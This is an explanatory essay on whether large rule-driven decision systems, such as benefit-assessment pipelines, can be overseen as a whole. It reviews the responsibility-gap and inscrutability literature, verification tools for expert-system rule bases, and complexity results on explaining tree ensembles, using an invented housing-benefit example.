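# Why no one can oversee a large rule-driven decision system as a whole, and what audits and documentation can do about it

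## What end-to-end oversight means and why it is said to fail

A decision system is the whole arrangement of data, models, hand-written rules and people that turns a case into a decision. Public agencies use such systems to decide who receives a benefit, banks to grant credit, and hospitals to help choose treatments. Lawmakers and the writers of ethics codes have often asked for a human in charge of these systems. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes human oversight as central to ethical guidelines and to legislation, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its AI Act. Such a requirement only helps if somebody can oversee the system, and since the early 2000s a number of writers have argued that nobody can oversee a large one.

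### One application, four stages

Take an invented but ordinary case. A woman who works variable hours in a restaurant applies for a housing benefit, and her application passes through four stages:

1. A data-matching program compares the income she declared with the tax authority's records and stores the difference.
2. A model that the agency trained on old cases gives the application a risk score from 0 to 100, an estimate of how likely the claim is to contain an error.
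3. Another program applies several hundred rules that staff have written over the years. One of them reads: if the score is above 70 and the income difference is above 10%, hold the payment.
4. A caseworker sees the recommendation and approves, refuses or asks for more papers.

A rule is a condition and what follows from it. A person wrote the hold-payment rule, but rules can also be learned from data. If the risk model is a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a score), each path from the first question to a score is also a rule, although nobody wrote it. A rule base is a set of hand-written rules that a program applies together.

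Now suppose that irregular hours add 20 points to an applicant's score only if the applicant moved house in the past year. Nobody can then say how irregular hours affect an application without knowing whether the applicant moved. This is called an interaction, which means that the effect of one input or rule depends on the value of another.

A dependency is a link through which a change in one rule, dataset or component alters what another does. Suppose the tax authority starts sending yearly income figures instead of monthly ones, and the matching program divides them by twelve. The income the restaurant worker declared for a quiet month now looks too low. The income difference grows, the score rises because the model uses that difference as an input, and the hold-payment rule stops a payment that it would have let through a week earlier. Nobody changed the rule, and a reviewer who reads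 it will find nothing wrong. Unlike interactions, which exist even in a system that never changes, dependencies cause trouble when something changes, quite possibly in an office whose staff have never heard of the rule.

An audit is a structured examination of a system against a stated standard, by its operator or an outsider. An auditor might check whether the agency wrongly holds payments more often for part-time workers than for other people. What she can check depends on her access. With black-box access, she can only submit made-up applications and see the decisions. With white-box access, she can also inspect the internals, such as the model's trees or weights and the program code.

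End-to-end oversight, or holistic oversight, is the ability to follow, check and correct the whole path from input data to the decision's effect. It is more demanding than an audit. In the benefit office, someone with this ability could start from the stopped payment, trace it back to the change in the tax data, find the other applicants affected by the change, and put all of it right. The caseworker at stage four is a human in the loop and may well overrule the hold on this one application, but she has no way of knowing about the other applicants.

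### The claim of 2016 and the argument behind it

Mittelstadt and colleagues (2016), in *The ethics of algorithms*, reviewed the ethical debate about algorithms and sorted its concerns under six headings. Some deal with the quality of the evidence an algorithm produces and some with its effects on people. Another, traceability, is the difficulty of finding out what caused a harmful outcome and who should answer for it. They claim that "countless decision-making rules and lines of code" prevent anyone from seeing a system's pathways and dependencies as a whole. This claim supports an argument about responsibility. If people deserve blame only for what they could control, and nobody can follow the system, then perhaps nobody deserves blame when it stops payments it should have made.

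The premise about control comes from Matthias (2004), *The responsibility gap*. He argued that the operating manual of an ordinary machine determines who is responsible for the results. The manual sets out what the machine will do, so an operator who uses it as described has control over it and is responsible for what happens. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. This division no longer works when machines go on learning while in use. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's waiting times converge on the best achievable average, but it could not have predicted this wait, because the lift had by then altered its own parameters to suit the traffic in the building. Matthias calls this a responsibility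 gap because neither the operator nor the manufacturer had enough control to bear the responsibility.

He also named two situations in which a human cannot supervise a running machine. In one, the machine has more information than its operator. In the other, it works too fast, and with too many variables, for anyone to control it in real time, as with the software that runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. Only the number of variables carries over well to the benefit office. Speed matters little there, because an official can take a week over a payment. The first situation also fits poorly, since in one of his examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in a remote rural area, the problem is the lack of a pathologist.

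Matthias, by contrast, thought people could inspect hand-written rules and correct them if need be. He wrote that a neural network holds its knowledge in a matrix of weights that nobody can read directly, while an expert system holds its knowledge in explicit statements that people can inspect at any time. He conceded that the order in which such a program applies its rules is hard to describe, but did not think this a big problem. The 2016 claim by Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore goes further than Matthias, its source, though they could cite a remark by the machine-learning researcher Martijn van Otterlo that hundreds of rules are very hard to inspect.

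Both can be right. Matthias illustrated his point with a few rules for diagnosing faults in a motor, which a mechanic could read in minutes. With several hundred rules, a person can still open and change any one of them, but she may not be able to tell how her change alters the effect of the others. That depends on more than the number of rules, since a thousand rules that never bear on the same application may be easier to oversee than thirty that all do.

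### Secrecy, expertise and scale

The 2016 paper also drew on sociologist Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), which separates three sources of opacity in machine learning. The first is secrecy. The firm that sold the agency its risk model may treat it as a trade secret, or the agency may withhold it for fear that applicants will game it. The second is a lack of technical literacy, as when a tenants' lawyer obtains the source code but cannot read it. The third is scale and complexity, which can prevent even a trained reader with full access from understanding the system.

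Selbst and Barocas (2018) adopted and refined this division in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. They pointed out that secrecy and missing expertise are old complaints that apply just as well to decisions made without a computer. They called the remaining difficulty inscrutability, a situation in which the rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection and resist comprehension". Interdependence matters most here, because a reader who checks rules one at a time misses it.

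They also tied complexity to four mathematical properties: linearity, monotonicity, continuity and dimensionality. The risk score is linear in the income difference if each further €100 adds the same number of points. It is monotonic if a larger difference never lowers it, and continuous if small changes in income produce only small changes in the score. Dimensionality is the number of variables the model considers. Nobody can draw a relationship among more than three, and each added variable brings more interactions to keep in mind. A model that lacks the first three properties, or has a great many variables, is harder to predict. The benefit office's hand-written rule is also discontinuous, since a score of 70 changes nothing but a score of 71 can stop the rent.

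These properties help or hinder mental simulation, the ability to work out in one's head what output a given input will produce. Selbst and Barocas treat this ability as the minimum that understanding could mean, and say that a model becomes inscrutable when it is too complex for people to simulate. They allow for partial simulation, though. A caseworker may know exactly how a rise in rent affects a claim but not know how a change of employer does. Many benefit systems, including ones that ran on paper, would probably fail a standard of complete simulation, so it seems better to treat inscrutability as a matter of degree.

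A model can be simple enough to simulate and still make no sense, for example if it gave higher risk scores to people who apply on Sundays. Selbst and Barocas call such a model nonintuitive and treat this as a separate problem from those above. Someone who has read the rule still doesn't know why anyone should rely on it. They argue that she needs an account of how the developers built the model.

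This general explanation has since appeared in official guidance. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* traces opacity in machine learning to data with many dimensions, complex code and decision logic that changes.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also distinguish oversight that is technically infeasible from oversight that is prevented by a lack of expertise, access or resources. Secrecy and technical illiteracy are clearly practical barriers, since courts can order disclosure and agencies can hire experts. Scale is harder to classify, because one auditor with a week could not work through eight hundred rules and their combinations, but a team with a year might. Matthias had already named both kinds of obstacle when he wrote that supervision can be impossible "either in principle or for economic reasons". The two kinds call for different responses, and an agency that says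 nobody can oversee its system may only mean that it has not funded an attempt.

A footnote in *The ethics of algorithms* makes the line less firm by raising the question of whether comprehension that depends on tools still counts as human comprehension. Suppose an analyst runs a program that lists every applicant whose payment stopped because of the new tax figures. She understands the list but may understand nothing about the model. If that counts as comprehension, the range of what is infeasible to comprehend shrinks each time the tools improve. The answer hardly matters for correcting the error, because a reliable list is enough to restore the payments, but it matters more for assigning blame. Matthias held that a person is responsible only if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action, and it is unclear how much of that knowledge can be stored in a tool rather than in her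 own mind.

### Kroll's objection

The computer scientist Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, calls the idea that large systems cannot be understood a category error. He argues that people who say they cannot understand an algorithm are examining how it works when they should be examining the people who chose to use it. Somebody at the agency decided, for good or bad reasons, that this system was fit to help decide housing claims. An investigator can ask what the system was for, who set its requirements, what alternatives the designers rejected, and how anyone knows that it meets the requirements in practice. Kroll calls this intensional understanding, a term from logic, where an intensional definition gives the rule for belonging to a collection. Its counterpart, extensional understanding, comes from examining the system's inputs, outputs and outcomes in the world, and neither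 kind requires anyone to trace every rule.

Kroll argues that complexity is also a choice, in reply to the objection that some systems are too complex, and he points to aviation. Aircraft are enormously complex, yet they come with robust safety guarantees. Their engineers begin with invariants, which are properties that must always hold. For example, if moving the pilot's control must always move the control surface, the engineers may fit several actuators so that the others still work when one fails. In the benefit office, the agency could similarly require that no payment stops before a caseworker has signed and the applicant has had notice. Engineers could enforce that rule at a single point near the end of the path, whatever the risk model does upstream.

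This argument shows that some important properties of a system do not depend on anyone understanding the whole. But the invariant guarantees the restaurant worker only a signature and a letter, not a correct hold, and a correct benefit decision is harder to specify than the movement of a wing flap. Kroll himself regards building values such as fairness into engineering requirements as an open problem, and a political one where values conflict.

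Kroll also concedes that software analysis has fundamental limits, so disclosing the code is not enough to make a system understood. He accepts that audits can often show that a system is doing harm but are not guaranteed to uncover its mechanism. Records of the design process almost always exist, he says, but the people who need them for a review generally cannot get them. He also says that organisations too often apply learning methods to data without asking what the results ought to capture, and he calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice. His claim that systems can be understood therefore sometimes means that people could have understood the system if its builders had done their job properly.

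Kroll's argument may be enough to answer Matthias. He places blame at the earlier decision to put the system into use, when somebody did have control, rather than at the moment of failure. He compares this with medicine, where practitioners lack perfect foresight but are still responsible for falling below a standard of care. Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote about his lift example, where he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of the dangers.

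The applicant wants to know why her payment stopped, and the agency needs to know whose payments stopped for the same reason. Knowing the system's purposes and overall outcomes will not answer either question. Both need a record of how the system reached its decision in her case, which they can have only if someone designed the system to keep one. Kroll would agree that this depends on design, since he counts reproducibility among the properties engineers choose to build in or leave out.

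So the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Mittelstadt and colleagues say that nobody can follow the whole system, and Kroll replies that this isn't necessary for many purposes. How much Kroll's reply leaves uncovered depends on facts about actual systems, and three questions bear on it.

A program with full access to the rules and the model might prove something about the whole system, such as that no combination of inputs ever stops a payment without notice. The number of combinations makes this hard. Twenty yes-or-no conditions allow 1,048,576 combinations, and a benefit system has far more than twenty conditions.

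An outsider could test the system by submitting a few thousand made-up applications, but these might not include one from a seasonal worker in a quiet month.

Oversight also requires someone who can read the rules, or an explanation of them, and from that predict what the system will do with the next application and notice when it has gone wrong.

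## How faults hide among hand-written rules

A set of hand-written rules can contain contradictions and gaps that nobody notices while reading the rules one by one, even though anyone who knows the subject can understand each one. Matthias relied on that readability, which ought to make rules the easiest part of a decision system to oversee, when he distinguished expert systems from neural networks. The people who built expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s were less confident because they had found such faults, and they wrote programs to look for them. The results of those programs are some of the best evidence on whether a computer can check a rule base as a whole.

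### Seven rules for one dose

ONCOCIN was an expert system that advised physicians at a Stanford clinic on patients in experimental cancer treatments. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program that checked ONCOCIN's rules while the team was still writing them. In the paper's worked example, a builder has just added one rule and deleted another, and wants to check whether these changes caused errors in the dose of the drug cytoxan.

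Seven rules set the dose based on three yes-or-no conditions: whether the patient's blood counts call for a lower dose, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it is the first cycle since significant radiation treatment. The program lists all eight combinations of these conditions and works out which rules apply to each.

| Combination | Blood counts call for lower dose | First cycle of chemotherapy | First cycle since radiation | Rules that give a dose | Finding |
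|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | no | yes | yes | 80 (default: 76) | none |
| C2 | yes | yes | yes | 667 and 67 | redundancy |
| C3 | no | yes | no | default: 76 | none |
| C4 | yes | yes | no | none | missing rule |
| C5 | no | no | yes | 82 (default: 76) | none |
| C6 | yes | no | yes | 600 and 69 | conflict |
| C7 | no | no | no | default: 76 | none |
| C8 | yes | no | no | none | missing rule |

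Rule 76 is a default, which ONCOCIN tries only when no other rule has given a dose, so it does not clash with rules 80 and 82. Rules 600 and 69 clash because both refer to the lower of 250 milligrams per square metre and the previous dose, but only rule 69 reduces the dose for the blood counts. ONCOCIN stops once one rule has supplied a value, so the dose in C6 depends on which of the two it tries first.

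In C2, two rules give the same dose. This does no harm until someone revises one rule and forgets the other, which makes C2 a conflict as well. C4 and C8 have no dose. All four problems affect patients whose blood counts call for a lower dose. The default rule covers only the other patients, so it fills every gap on their side of the table but leaves C4 and C8 empty.

An alert oncologist might have questioned rule 600 on its own. She could not have found the gaps by reading rules one at a time, because the gaps are not in any rule. She would also have needed to remember rule 67 while reading rule 667, and keeping earlier rules in mind is easy with seven rules but much harder with several hundred.

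Suwa and colleagues report that regular runs of the program turned up rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. Conflicts and redundancies mostly arose because somebody had filed a rule under the wrong drug or treatment. The program once proposed a missing rule for a combination that made no sense, and discussing it led the team to realise that several yes-or-no conditions were really different values of a single condition. Both specialists and programmers found the tables much easier to interpret than a list of rules. The paper gives no count of the errors, so it is hard to say how much difference the program made.

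The method also needs small tables. ONCOCIN's rules happened to fall into small groups, one for each decision in each treatment, but many rule bases don't divide this way. In *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992) mention two of their own rule bases, of about 150 and 500 rules, in which over 90% of the rules set the value of the same item, so nearly all the rules in each would go into one very large table.

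### Four kinds of anomaly

Preece and Shinghal (1994), in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, sort what a checking program can look for into four types. The housing office from the earlier example could have any of them:

- Redundancy: the agency could delete a rule without changing any result. "If the applicant is a student under 25, ask for more papers" is redundant if another rule asks every student for more papers.
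- Ambivalence: acceptable inputs lead to conclusions that cannot both hold. One rule refuses anyone whose rent is above €900, another approves anyone with a disabled child, and some applicants have both.
- Circularity: a conclusion depends on itself. Two people form a household if they share a budget, and they share a budget if they form a household.
- Deficiency: acceptable inputs lead to no conclusion. There are rules for tenants and rules for owners, but none for lodgers.

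They call these anomalies, and insist that an anomaly is a symptom of a probable error, not an error in itself. The rule about students under 25 may be a harmless leftover, or its author may have forgotten a condition. In the second case the redundancy is a sign of missing knowledge, and deleting the rule would make matters worse. The circular rules about households work if the caseworker can enter one of the two facts by hand. A gap doesn't matter if no real applicant ever falls into it.

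Suwa and colleagues thought that only a conflict is certain to be an error. But a checking program cannot detect from the wording alone that "tenant" and "owner" are incompatible descriptions of the same person in the same flat, or that "hold the payment" and "pay today" are incompatible instructions. Someone who knows the subject has to declare which things exclude each other, and the program can find only the contradictions that follow from those declarations.

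### What each check costs

The anomalies also differ in how much work it takes to find them. Preece and Shinghal distinguish three levels.

The fastest check tests whether an input or another rule can supply each condition in a rule, and whether anything uses each conclusion. It catches misspellings and abandoned rules, and takes about n steps for n rules. A check for duplicate or contradictory pairs compares every rule with every other, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or on the order of n². The third check follows chains, in which one rule's conclusion is a condition of the next. If a rule has b conditions on average and a chain has d rules, there are about b^d paths to follow.

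Suppose the housing office has 800 rules with three conditions each. The connectivity check takes about 800 steps and the pair check takes 319,600 comparisons, which a computer can do easily. With chains of four rules there are 3⁴ = 81 paths. With chains of ten there are 59,049, and with chains of twenty about 3.5 billion. If the office doubles the number of rules, the pair check takes four times as long, but the number of paths need not change, because it grows when rules depend on one another.

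The expensive check is necessary because a fault can be spread along a chain. Take four rules:

1. If the applicant is a seasonal worker, her income is irregular.
2. If her income is irregular, the file needs a review.
3. If the file needs a review, hold the payment.
4. If the applicant is a seasonal worker, do not hold the payment.

Every seasonal worker meets the conditions for both a hold and no hold. But a pair check, as Preece and Shinghal define it, reports two rules with contradictory conclusions only if the conditions of one include the conditions of the other. "The file needs a review" and "the applicant is a seasonal worker" are different conditions, so rules 3 and 4 pass, and no other two rules contradict each other. A looser check that reported any two contradictory rules that might apply together would hardly help, because it would match nearly every reason for paying with nearly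 every reason for not paying, and nobody would read such a long list.

KB-Reducer, which Allen Ginsberg built at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987, finds the contradiction by working upwards from the inputs. It gives each conclusion a label that lists the smallest sets of inputs leading to it. "Irregular income" gets the label "seasonal worker". Through rules 2 and 3, "review" and then "hold" get the same label, and through rule 4 so does "do not hold". Because "hold" and "do not hold" exclude each other but share a set of inputs, the program reports both, along with the rules involved.

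According to Preece and colleagues, KB-Reducer needed ten hours of processor time to check 570 rules on a workstation of the period, and generated 35,000 sets of inputs in the process. In the worst case the number is 3ⁿ for n inputs, because a conclusion may require each input to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it. For 25 inputs that is 847 billion. Ginsberg expected this to happen rarely, since somebody would first have to write rules that drew so many distinctions. Boeing's experience seems to support this. Preece (1994), in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, reports that the company used a later version on seven of its systems, found a variety of faults, and never met the worst case, though the tool still needed a great deal of computation. The effort of writing rules by hand does not limit a learned model in this way, and the proofs about such models are much less encouraging.

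Missing rules are the hardest faults to look for, because the checking program has to find combinations of data values that no rule covers. One rule base that Preece and colleagues describe had only 162 rules, but it used 16 items of data with six possible values each. A full table of the ONCOCIN kind would have had 6¹⁶ rows, or about 2.8 trillion. Their tool, COVER, generated 168,000 combinations. For another rule base, with 49 items of three values each, COVER generated 11,000 combinations, while a full table would have needed about 2.4 × 10²³ rows.

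COVER makes these savings in two ways. First, it starts with small combinations, and once it has found that no rule covers "lodger", it doesn't list lodgers with and without children separately, which loses nothing. Second, it combines only items that the existing rules already connect. This is risky because authors tend to overlook the same combinations that COVER skips. If nobody at the housing office ever wrote a rule linking seasonal work to the way the tax authority reports income, for example, COVER may never generate that combination.

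If rules can use all of first-order logic, with variables that stand for any person or thing, no program can answer every question about what follows from them, however much computing power it has. Practical tools therefore accept only restricted kinds of rules.

### COVER on five finished systems

Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on five rule bases. All five were finished systems, which their builders had tested, typically on a large number of real and invented cases, and had delivered to users. One of them, NEURON, was a program for neurological diagnosis from Concordia University. Preece (1998), in *Building the Right System Right*, later published figures for the other four, with size measured in rules or their equivalent:

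| System | Built for | Purpose | Size | Anomalies | Types found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU FDIR | NASA | fault diagnosis | 170 | 10 | redundancy |
| TAPES | 3M | product selection | 230 | 25 | redundancy, ambivalence, deficiency |
| DISPLAN | UK health service | health care planning | 405 | 66 | all four |
| DMS1 | Bell Canada | fault diagnosis | 1,060 | 17 | redundancy, ambivalence |

The entry for DMS1 shows no missing rules, but the 1994 paper describes one that COVER reported there, which turned out to be a false alarm. The later figures may therefore omit some anomalies that were not errors.

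The connectivity and pair checks took seconds on every system. The chain check took seconds or minutes on four of them and hours on DMS1. Its running time did not depend on the number of rules, and it never came near the theoretical worst case, because the chains were short. Preece and Shinghal suspect, from experience and anecdote, that short chains are normal in practice. If so, computing time was not the main obstacle to checking rule bases of this size even in the early 1990s, and it would be less of an obstacle now.

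MMU FDIR diagnosed faults in the thruster backpack that NASA astronauts used to fly outside the shuttle. One of its rules was meant to report when the automatic attitude hold failed to correct a roll. The rule required the attitude hold to be off and the gyroscopes to be on, which cannot both be true, so it could never apply. The "off" was a typing error for "on". Testers can easily miss an error like this because its only sign is a missing warning, which they would notice only if they simulated that particular failure. Rushby and Crow (1990), who analysed the system separately for NASA, also found errors in it.

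The faults in DISPLAN were subtler. One rule was that a homeless patient will not be going home. Another was that every category in the home assessment is irrelevant for a homeless patient. Both rules are sensible, but the list of home assessment categories included "going home", so the system could conclude both that the answer was "no" and that the question was irrelevant. A reviewer who read the two rules would not see this conflict unless she also looked up the list.

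In DMS1, one rule listed the circuit cards to replace when four warning lamps were lit. A second rule covered three of the same lamps and listed one card fewer. Both rules applied when all four lamps were lit, and the advice was right only because the software tried rules in file order and the four-lamp rule came first. Anyone who rearranged the file could therefore have changed the advice without editing any rule, though Matthias had not thought rule order a big problem. COVER reported the pair, but the builders left it alone because the system worked and a repair would have made the rules longer.

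Three types of anomaly often proved harmless: pairs of this kind, loops that the designers had intended, and missing rules for situations in which the system was supposed to do nothing. The other types frequently pointed to real errors. The cheapest check, for connectivity, found the highest percentage of faults, which suggests that an agency with little money could start there.

Preece and Shinghal admit that five systems are a small sample, and they were evaluating COVER, a tool from their own group. They also could not say how many errors COVER had missed, because nobody knew how many the systems contained.

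### Errors that leave no anomaly

Suppose somebody at the housing office types 7 instead of 70 in the rule that holds payments above a certain risk score. The rule base now stops payments to nearly everyone whose declared income differs from the tax records. None of the checks described so far would report the error, because the rules still contain no contradictions, loops or gaps.

Preece, Talbot and Vignollet (1997), in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, tested how well tools find faults planted in a system of 207 rules that monitored satellite batteries for the European Space Agency. People experienced in building such systems made three faulty versions, each with about 25 plausible faults. The researchers then ran a consistency checker, a simple completeness checker and a tool that generated test cases on each version. In every version, the consistency checker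 found more than 35% of the faults, testing found at least 31%, and the completeness checker found more than 27%. Together they found more than 61%. Each caught faults that the others missed, and the completeness checker was particularly good at detecting deleted rules. The tools missed most wrong numbers because none was designed to find them.

So three different methods together missed up to two faults in five, on a system of modest size. The figure might well be worse for an ordinary office, because the researchers had a correct version of the system, which they used in place of an expert to identify wrong results. The housing office has no such copy. On the other hand, people needed only about two hours per version to go through the consistency checker's results, compared with two days for the test results.

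Most developers seem to have used neither. Preece cites a survey of business applications in which the most common method was to have someone read the rules, which he considers the least reliable method. He also cites an experiment on two systems from the nuclear power industry in which checking tools significantly helped people find planted faults.

*Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* objects to the search for missing rules on the grounds that most of the possible combinations of data may never occur, and that experts start to speculate when they have to give an answer for cases outside their experience. A rule base that covers everything might then be worse than one with gaps, because the guesses look just like the rules based on knowledge. For the housing office, sending an uncovered case to a caseworker would probably be safer than inventing a rule for it, provided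 that the system can recognise such cases.

Researchers have not settled these questions since. According to *Validation of knowledge-based systems* (2015), a review of the field, research on the subject had fallen drastically by then. Agencies and companies kept writing rules despite the decline in research.

### XCON and the cost of change

Some of the faults that COVER found came from later changes. In DISPLAN, somebody had introduced the idea that an assessment could be irrelevant without revising the older rules it affected. Changes like this can introduce faults into a rule base that had passed every check.

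The best-known case of this is XCON, the program that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers. It took a customer's order and worked out which components the machine needed and how they fitted together. By 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year as the company brought out new products, or roughly a dozen every working day. XCON still performed well, but its developers found it harder and harder to change.

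Anomaly checks like those described above would have been of limited use on XCON. A program could compare all 19 million pairs of its rules, but the tools treat a rule as a statement that is either true or false. XCON's rules were closer to instructions, because each one changed a shared record of the configuration so far, and that record determined which rules could apply next. Preece says that treating rules as statements is too approximate for the checks to be very effective in languages like the one XCON used.

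Digital responded by rewriting the program in a new language, RIME. In the old version, much of the knowledge about when to do what was implicit in how one rule triggered another. In RIME, developers had to state that knowledge explicitly by giving each rule a defined place in the problem-solving process. A developer adding a new disk drive could then go to the right group of rules and have some idea of what else the change might affect.

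Soloway, Bachant and Jensen assessed the rewrite in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987), while Digital was still working on it. They could explain why a more explicit structure ought to make the rules easier to maintain, but it was too early to measure whether developers made fewer mistakes with it over several years of changes. They also did not set out to assess whether the 6,200 rules were correct as a whole. A rule base that is easy to change can still contain a conflict like the one in C6.

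## Why a model made of readable trees can be unreadable as a whole

The housing office's risk score comes from a learned model, and software can add rules to such a model far faster than Digital's staff could add them to XCON. Data about applicants usually comes as a table with one row per person, and Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, report that practitioners prefer tree ensembles for this kind of data. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees by adding them up or taking a vote. Each tree may be small enough to read in a minute, but Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, call ensembles "significantly harder" to analyse than single trees, and there are now proofs of how much harder they can be.

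### How boosting builds a score

One common way to build an ensemble is boosting, in which the software adds trees one at a time. Suppose the agency has 10,000 old claims, and 20% of them contained an error. It gives each claim a target of 100 if there was an error and 0 if there wasn't. The software then works as follows:

1. It gives every claim the same starting score, 20.
2. It calculates the gap between each claim's target and its current score. The gap is 80 for claims with an error and −20 for the others.
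3. It builds a small tree that predicts these gaps. Each leaf (the end of a path) stores the average gap of the claims that reach it. If half the claims in a leaf contained an error, the leaf's value is 30.
4. It adds a fraction of that value, say a tenth, to the score of every claim in the leaf. Those claims now score 23.
5. It recalculates the gaps, builds a second tree to predict them, and carries on until it has, say, 200 trees.

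Each tree therefore compensates for the errors of the trees before it, as Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani explain, which makes a late tree hard to interpret on its own. If tree 150 subtracts half a point when the rent is below €600, low rents are not necessarily associated with fewer errors. The first 149 trees may have given those applicants half a point too many. Random forests, the other common kind of ensemble, avoid this problem because the software trains the trees separately and then averages their results or takes a vote.

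To score a new application, the program runs it through all 200 trees and adds their results to the starting score. For a yes-or-no decision, it usually converts the total into a probability. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with three trees that use income, race and age to decide on a loan. An applicant with an income of 500, a race code of 1 and an age of 40 reaches leaves worth 0.85, 0.70 and 0.72. The total is 2.27, which a standard S-shaped function converts into a probability of about 0.91, so the model approves the loan.

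Those trees have three, four and two paths, so there are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 ways to combine one path from each. Everyone with an income from 300 up to 600, a race code below 2 and an age under 50 has the same combination as the applicant and gets the same score. A reader could work through all 24 in an afternoon.

### Counting the parts

A full tree of depth 4 has 15 conditions (one at the top, then two, four and eight) and 16 leaves. A model with 200 of these trees has up to 3,000 conditions and 3,200 paths. One application passes through four conditions in each tree, so 800 conditions contribute to a single score.

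This is an ordinary size. *Green ACO* (2026), which describes a way to solve optimisation problems with less energy, uses a boosted model of 300 trees of depth 4 to predict energy use from only twelve variables. If the trees are full, each variable appears in 375 conditions on average. In the housing model, one tree might test whether the income difference is above 10%, another whether it is above 10.4%, and a third whether it is above 9.7% for people who have moved, so no single place in the model shows the effect of the income difference.

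With 16 paths in each of 200 trees, the number of ways to combine one path from each tree has 241 digits. Most of these combinations are impossible because their conditions contradict each other. But if the trees' 3,000 conditions are spread evenly over 20 variables, their thresholds can still divide the possible applicants into as many as 151²⁰ groups, or about 4 × 10⁴³.

Two harmless trees can also add up to an odd pattern that neither contains. Suppose one tree subtracts 10 points if the declared income is above €1,500, and another adds 10 points if it is above €1,520. Someone who declares €1,510 then scores 10 points lower than people who declare €1,490 or €1,530.

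Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, call such a jump back and forth within a small range a glitch. They say it requires two trees that test the same variable at different thresholds. A single tree could also produce one by testing the same variable twice, but both conditions would then lie on one path, where a reader might notice them.

Chandra and colleagues trained a model on public breast cancer data and found a glitch in how it handled a variable that measures dents in the outlines of cells. More dents usually indicate a higher likelihood of cancer. But for one combination of the other measurements, the predicted likelihood fell sharply and rose again within a tiny range of that variable. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

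### Sufficient reasons

The restaurant worker wants to know what in her application led to the result, and a list of 800 conditions is of no use to her. One exact answer is a sufficient reason, which is a set of input values that guarantees the model's decision whatever the other inputs are.

Suppose a small ensemble has three trees with one condition each, and the majority decides. The first tree votes to flag a claim if the applicant works irregular hours, the second if she moved in the past year, and the third if she has changed employer. An applicant who meets the first two conditions but not the third is represented as (1,1,0), where 1 means yes and 0 means no, and the model flags her claim by two votes to one.

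If the first two values stay fixed, only (1,1,0) and (1,1,1) are possible, and both lead to a flag. The first two values together are therefore a sufficient reason. Neither is sufficient alone, because the first also allows (1,0,0) and the second also allows (0,1,0), each of which gets only one vote. The third value is a vote against the flag, so it cannot guarantee a flag either.

The obvious way to check a sufficient reason is to try every combination of the inputs it leaves free. Each extra yes-or-no input doubles the number of combinations. At a million combinations per second, checking 30 free inputs takes about 18 minutes, 40 takes almost 13 days and 50 takes nearly 36 years.

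For a single tree, a much faster method is to cross out every branch that contradicts the fixed values and check whether all the remaining leaves give the same decision. If they do, the values are a sufficient reason. According to *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022), this takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

The shortcut fails for an ensemble because leaves that remain possible in separate trees may be impossible together. Suppose the program is calculating the lowest possible score. The lowest remaining leaf in one tree may require a rent above €900, while the lowest in another requires a rent below €700. No applicant can reach both leaves, so adding them gives a score that no applicant can have. The program therefore has to work out which leaves are compatible across all 200 trees at once.

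Even when checking is easy, there may be a great many reasons to choose from. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) reports that a single tree's classification of one picture of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons, some of them very different from each other. If an agency gives an applicant one reason out of billions, that reason may be correct and still leave out something she would have wanted to know.

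### Five tasks, for one tree and for many

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, compared how hard it is for a computer to explain single models and ensembles. They call a model interpretable if a program can produce explanations of its decisions efficiently. This is a narrower standard than the mental simulation that Selbst and Barocas had in mind, because a program might quickly produce an explanation that nobody can follow. Their results for decision trees are these:

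| Task | Single tree | Tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether given values are a sufficient reason | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Find the fewest inputs whose change could alter the decision | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Calculate the share of other inputs that leaves the decision unchanged | polynomial time | #P-complete |
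| Calculate a Shapley score for one input | polynomial time | #P-hard |

The terms in the table describe how the work grows with the size of the model:

- Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. If the power is two, a model twice as large takes about four times as long.
- NP covers questions where a program can quickly confirm a "yes" once somebody supplies an example. If the question is whether changing at most three inputs could lift the flag, a changed application that avoids it is the example. Finding one may take very long.
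- coNP is the reverse. One counterexample settles a "no", as (1,0,0) did above, but a "yes" means that no counterexample exists anywhere.
- Σ₂ᴾ combines the two difficulties. The program has to find a set of values such that no combination of the others changes the decision, so even confirming a proposed answer is a coNP problem.
- #P is about counting. It isn't enough to find one combination that changes the decision, because the program has to know how many there are.

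A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Assuming P ≠ NP, as is standard, no polynomial-time method exists for any entry in the right-hand column. The third task is hard even for one tree because there are so many candidates, although each is easy to check.

Formally, the second and third tasks are to decide whether an answer of at most a given size exists. Bassan and colleagues present their proofs for yes-or-no inputs but say the findings also hold for inputs such as income.

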